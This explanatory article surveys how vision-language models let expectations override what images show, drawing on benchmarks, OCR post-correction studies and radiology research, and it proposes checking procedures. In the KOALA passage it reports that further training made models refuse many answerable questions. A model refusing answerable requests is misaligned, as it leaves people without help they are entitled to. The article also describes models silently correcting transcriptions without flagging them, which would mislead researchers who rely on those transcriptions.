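The test used 300 pairs of generated pictures, each with an unusual version and a matched ordinary one. The pairs were split equally among counts, relations (such as a mouse hunting a cat) and attributes (such as a blue banana). The models saw one picture at a time. On multiple-choice questions, eight models from 2025 and early 2026 averaged 92.6% on ordinary pictures and 66.9% on unusual ones. Depending on the model, 58% to 86% of the errors on unusual pictures matched the usual answer, compared with 33% if the model had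 picked wrong options at random.

| Model | Ordinary pictures | Unusual pictures | Errors matching the usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.65% | 58.86% | 73.17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.00% | 81.67% | 58.18% |

Which model is better depends on the share r of pictures in a collection that are unusual. GPT-5.4's expected accuracy is 94.65(1 − r) + 58.86r, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's is 89.00(1 − r) + 81.67r. GPT-5.4 would therefore make fewer errors than Gemini 3.1 Pro if r is below about 20%, and more if r is above it. This threshold is approximate because the models' gap on ordinary pictures comes from only about 17 questions.

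Some of the questions are also poor tests of an image-only rule. One is about the density of a piece of foam, which a viewer can only infer. Another is "What is unusual about the hands in this image?", even when the hands are ordinary. The counting questions are mostly better tests, and GPT-5.4 scored 48% on the unusual ones and 90% on the ordinary ones.

### Transcribing what is on the page

A reader who sees "prbolem" can safely infer that the writer meant "problem". The corrected word is more useful to a search engine, but a teacher marking spelling needs the transcription to keep the error. *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (2026) describes a contest that favours correct word forms over exact reproduction because its goal is searchable text.

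Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, measured how often models make such corrections without flagging them. They altered about 5% of the characters in 1,455 one-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean, by scrambling letters or replacing them with similar-looking or random ones. They then rendered the text clearly enough for a system to read every altered word. They tested 15 systems, including general VLMs, VLMs specialised for reading documents, and two traditional text-recognition programs.

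On the scrambled English pages, the traditional programs and Gemini 3 Flash never restored the original spelling when they misread an altered word. Such restorations made up 24% of GPT-5.4-mini's errors on altered words, 27% of Qwen3.5-4B's and 59% of those by olmOCR-2-7B, a specialised VLM. But errors were uncommon, and multiplying these shares by each model's error rate shows that Qwen3.5-4B restored about 0.8% of all altered words and olmOCR about 2.8%. Each page had roughly 44 altered words, so olmOCR made about one silent correction per page.

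In a separate test, Qwen3-VL-4B had to read one highlighted word. It restored 4.9% of scrambled words and 6.0% of words with similar-looking letters, but none of the words with random letters. This pattern partly fits a sensible use of prior knowledge, since random letters don't suggest a particular word. But the altered words were legible, so the model had no need to guess.

Instructing Qwen3-VL-4B to transcribe everything exactly as it appears cut the extra word errors caused by scrambling from 2.04 to 1.07 percentage points, but raised the error rate on unaltered pages from 0.29% to 0.66%. On those figures, the instruction reduces total errors only if more than about 38% of the pages are scrambled like the test pages. An archivist might still want it for a collection with fewer scrambled pages, because a plausible wrong word is harder to notice than a garbled one.

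*Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* shows why error counts can mislead. On a 161-word passage from a legal roll, the project's own model (2026) made 24 errors, which Gemini's corrections reduced to 10. The team's three medievalists still thought the corrected version might mislead researchers more. Readers can often spot a misspelled word, but a wrong word that reads naturally gives them no reason to check the original.

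Two experiments on Ancient Greek and Arabic books show that the value of prior knowledge also depends on the language. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) first altered characters in clearly rendered text, which raised error rates by 11 to 42 points for five VLMs and by 3 to 6 for two traditional systems. They then had a language model correct transcriptions of real scans from prior knowledge alone, without access to the page images. The corrections significantly improved the transcriptions of four of seven systems in Greek and worsened those of six of seven in Arabic.

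Models are also inconsistent about what they correct. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) found that Qwen 3.6 corrected the misspelling *avejas* but kept *permamentes* in historical Uruguayan documents. A historian studying spelling could therefore not assume that the model had kept every error, or that it had corrected every one. Prior knowledge can also make a text look older than it is. *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025) found that GPT-4o inserted archaic characters in 59% of the historical Russian files.

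### Reading a scan with the patient's history

Radiologists normally read scans with the patient's history. In *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*, Castillo, Steffens and colleagues (2020) reviewed 20 studies and concluded that clinical information makes reports more accurate. In one of those studies, by Rickett and colleagues (1992), readers' overall diagnostic accuracy on X-rays of injured limbs rose from 72.3% to 80.3% when they knew exactly where the patient had symptoms.

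A wrong clinical history can mislead radiologists. Leslie and colleagues (2000) found that three of five reports became less accurate when the request contained incorrect information. Babcook and colleagues (1993) found that radiologists identified more signs of disease on borderline normal chest X-rays when the history suggested illness.

The timing of the history also matters. Berbaum and colleagues (1994) measured an accuracy of 0.745 when readers had the history before viewing the image, 0.693 when they received it afterwards, and 0.675 without it. The history seems to help partly by telling readers where to look. Strictly separating observation from history would lose some of that benefit, so a reader who starts without the history should examine the image again after receiving it.

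Models can rely so heavily on a patient's history that the image hardly affects their answers. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, asked models whether chest X-rays were normal, using equal numbers of normal and abnormal cases. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time with both image and text, 83% with the text alone and 67% with the image alone. Its accuracy fell to 18% when the researchers replaced the text with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis, but was 82% when they replaced the image instead. This fits the earlier evidence that models can answer many medical benchmark questions without the images.

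GPT-5's choice may have been rational. If the text is right 83% of the time and the model's reading of the image 67%, and their errors are independent, the text will be right in about 71% of conflicts. The researchers made the text wrong every time, much as VLMBias gives every animal an extra leg. But a hospital buys an image reader to catch the cases where the notes are wrong, so a model that can't read images well enough to do that adds little, whichever source it follows.

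Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), in *MC-CXR*, tested accurate and misleading text separately. They asked ten models to choose one of 12 findings for each of 240 chest X-rays. From the image alone, GPT-5.5 was right 30.4% of the time. The last column below, calculated from GPT-5.5's scores, gives the share of texts that would have to be accurate for the added text to raise the model's overall accuracy.

| Text added to the image | Accurate text | Misleading text | Accurate share needed |
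|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the scan | 37.1% | 27.9% | 27% |
| Report on an earlier scan | 41.2% | 15.4% | 58% |
| Draft note on the current scan | 70.8% | 10.8% | 33% |

Real notes are probably accurate more often than that, so GPT-5.5 would usually do better with the text. The figures are rough, because some differences come from only a few cases and the misleading texts all pointed to a plausible wrong finding. They also give every error equal weight. Across the ten models, misleading draft notes overturned 78.1% of answers that had been right from the image alone. In a small trial, a prompt that warned GPT-5.5 about possible conflicts reduced such reversals.

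A model can also describe an image poorly even when its diagnoses improve. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports a test by Huppertz and colleagues in which clinical context raised GPT-4V's diagnostic accuracy from 8.3% to 29.1%. Across 412 responses with and without context, the model reported findings that were not in the image 258 times.

### Blurred and hidden details

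The prior is most useful when the picture contains no evidence either way. If a wall hides one of a dog's legs, Bayes' rule returns the base rate, and "four" is almost certainly right. But "four" is still an inference, so a careful answer would be "three legs visible, probably four".

How far to trust a guess based on prior knowledge depends on the subject. A smudged letter in a common word may have only one sensible reading, but a smudged digit in a serial number could be any of ten, so a model that fills it in will usually be wrong. Lee, Ak and colleagues describe a 2025 test by He and colleagues in which the correct transcription of a blurred or covered document leaves out illegible characters.

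Models often guess when the image lacks the evidence needed to answer. In *KOALA*, Carragher, Rao and colleagues (2025) used software to remove the object each question was about. For example, they removed a bat from a child's hand, then asked what the child was holding. None of the five models acknowledged the problem more than 30% of the time. A removed object isn't quite the same as a hidden one, but in both cases the model has to recognise that the picture doesn't contain the answer. Further training helped, but it also made models refuse many answerable questions about pairs of images.

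### Reporting both the observation and the expectation

A model can report both what the picture shows and what its prior knowledge predicts. It could answer, "Five legs are visible. Dogs normally have four, so someone may have edited the picture." Editors of old manuscripts already work this way. *Pre-Editorial Normalization for Automatically Transcribed Medieval Manuscripts in Old French and Latin* (2026) separates a transcription that imitates the page from a later, normalised version. In its example of an error by a model that transcribes and normalises at once, the abbreviation *dia* became *diaconus* (deacon) instead of *diabolus* (devil). A reader can correct this mistake if the abbreviation is still on record.

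Evidence is mixed on whether models can reliably produce both parts. In ConflictVis, models could usually state the common-sense expectation when they had no picture. With a picture, they may get the expectation wrong too. In Lietzow and colleagues' tests, models that saw a blue strawberry often said that strawberries are usually blue. Asking for the expectation in a separate request without the image is therefore safer.

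Models find it even harder to notice a conflict. Carragher and colleagues showed models two pictures of the same thing, one altered so that the pictures supported different answers. The models pointed out the conflict less than 1% of the time and otherwise picked one of the answers, apparently at random. Liang and Zhang (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors*, found that models were much worse than humans at finding misspellings in images, and especially at correcting them. Combining text recognition with correction improved the results.

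Conflicts between sources of information may be detectable in a model's activations even when its answer doesn't mention them. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, trained probes to detect such conflicts while three open models reasoned. The probes worked well overall, but conflicts between the picture and the model's prior knowledge were the hardest to detect. In one analysis, the probe missed 67.1% of the tokens involved. A product could use such a probe to send doubtful answers to a person, but not to confirm that the other answers are reliable.

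For now, the most practical method is to make separate requests and let software compare the answers:

1. Send the picture and ask only for what is visible, with "cannot tell" as an allowed answer.
2. Without the picture, ask what is usual for that kind of subject, or take the answer from a written specification.
3. Compare the two and send any disagreement to a person.
4. Keep both answers, so that a later reader can see which came from the picture.

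None of these studies tests the whole procedure. The procedure also can't correct a wrong observation. If the model answers "four" at the first step, the two answers agree, so nobody checks the image of the dog.

### Choosing the rule by the cost of each error

Let p be the probability that an unusual observation is correct. Flagging it for a check is worthwhile when

p × (cost of missing a real case) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm).

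For the viewer who reports five legs at a base rate of one in a thousand, p is about 8%, so flagging is worthwhile if a miss is more than about eleven times as bad as a false alarm. If a check takes one minute, flagging is worthwhile when a miss adds more than about eleven minutes of work.

Some users can decide without a calculation when prior knowledge should count. *Lighthouse* (2026), which describes an assistant for exploring civil-rights archives, treats losing information as better than inventing it, because invented text can create false historical claims.

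| Task | Costlier error | Rule to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning ordinary photographs | Reporting oddities that aren't there | Let the prior count |
| Making old newspapers searchable | Missing a word because of a misreading | Let the prior correct words, and keep the page image |
| Transcribing homework or historical records | Changing what the writer wrote | Typical-case rule, with illegible characters marked |
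| Reading a blurred serial number | Inventing a digit | Stored-facts rule, with "cannot tell" allowed |
| Inspecting parts for defects | Missing a defect | Typical-case rule for the count, then compare it with the specification |
| Reading a medical scan | Missing a finding, or inventing one because the notes suggest it | Typical-case rule for a first description, then a second look with the history |
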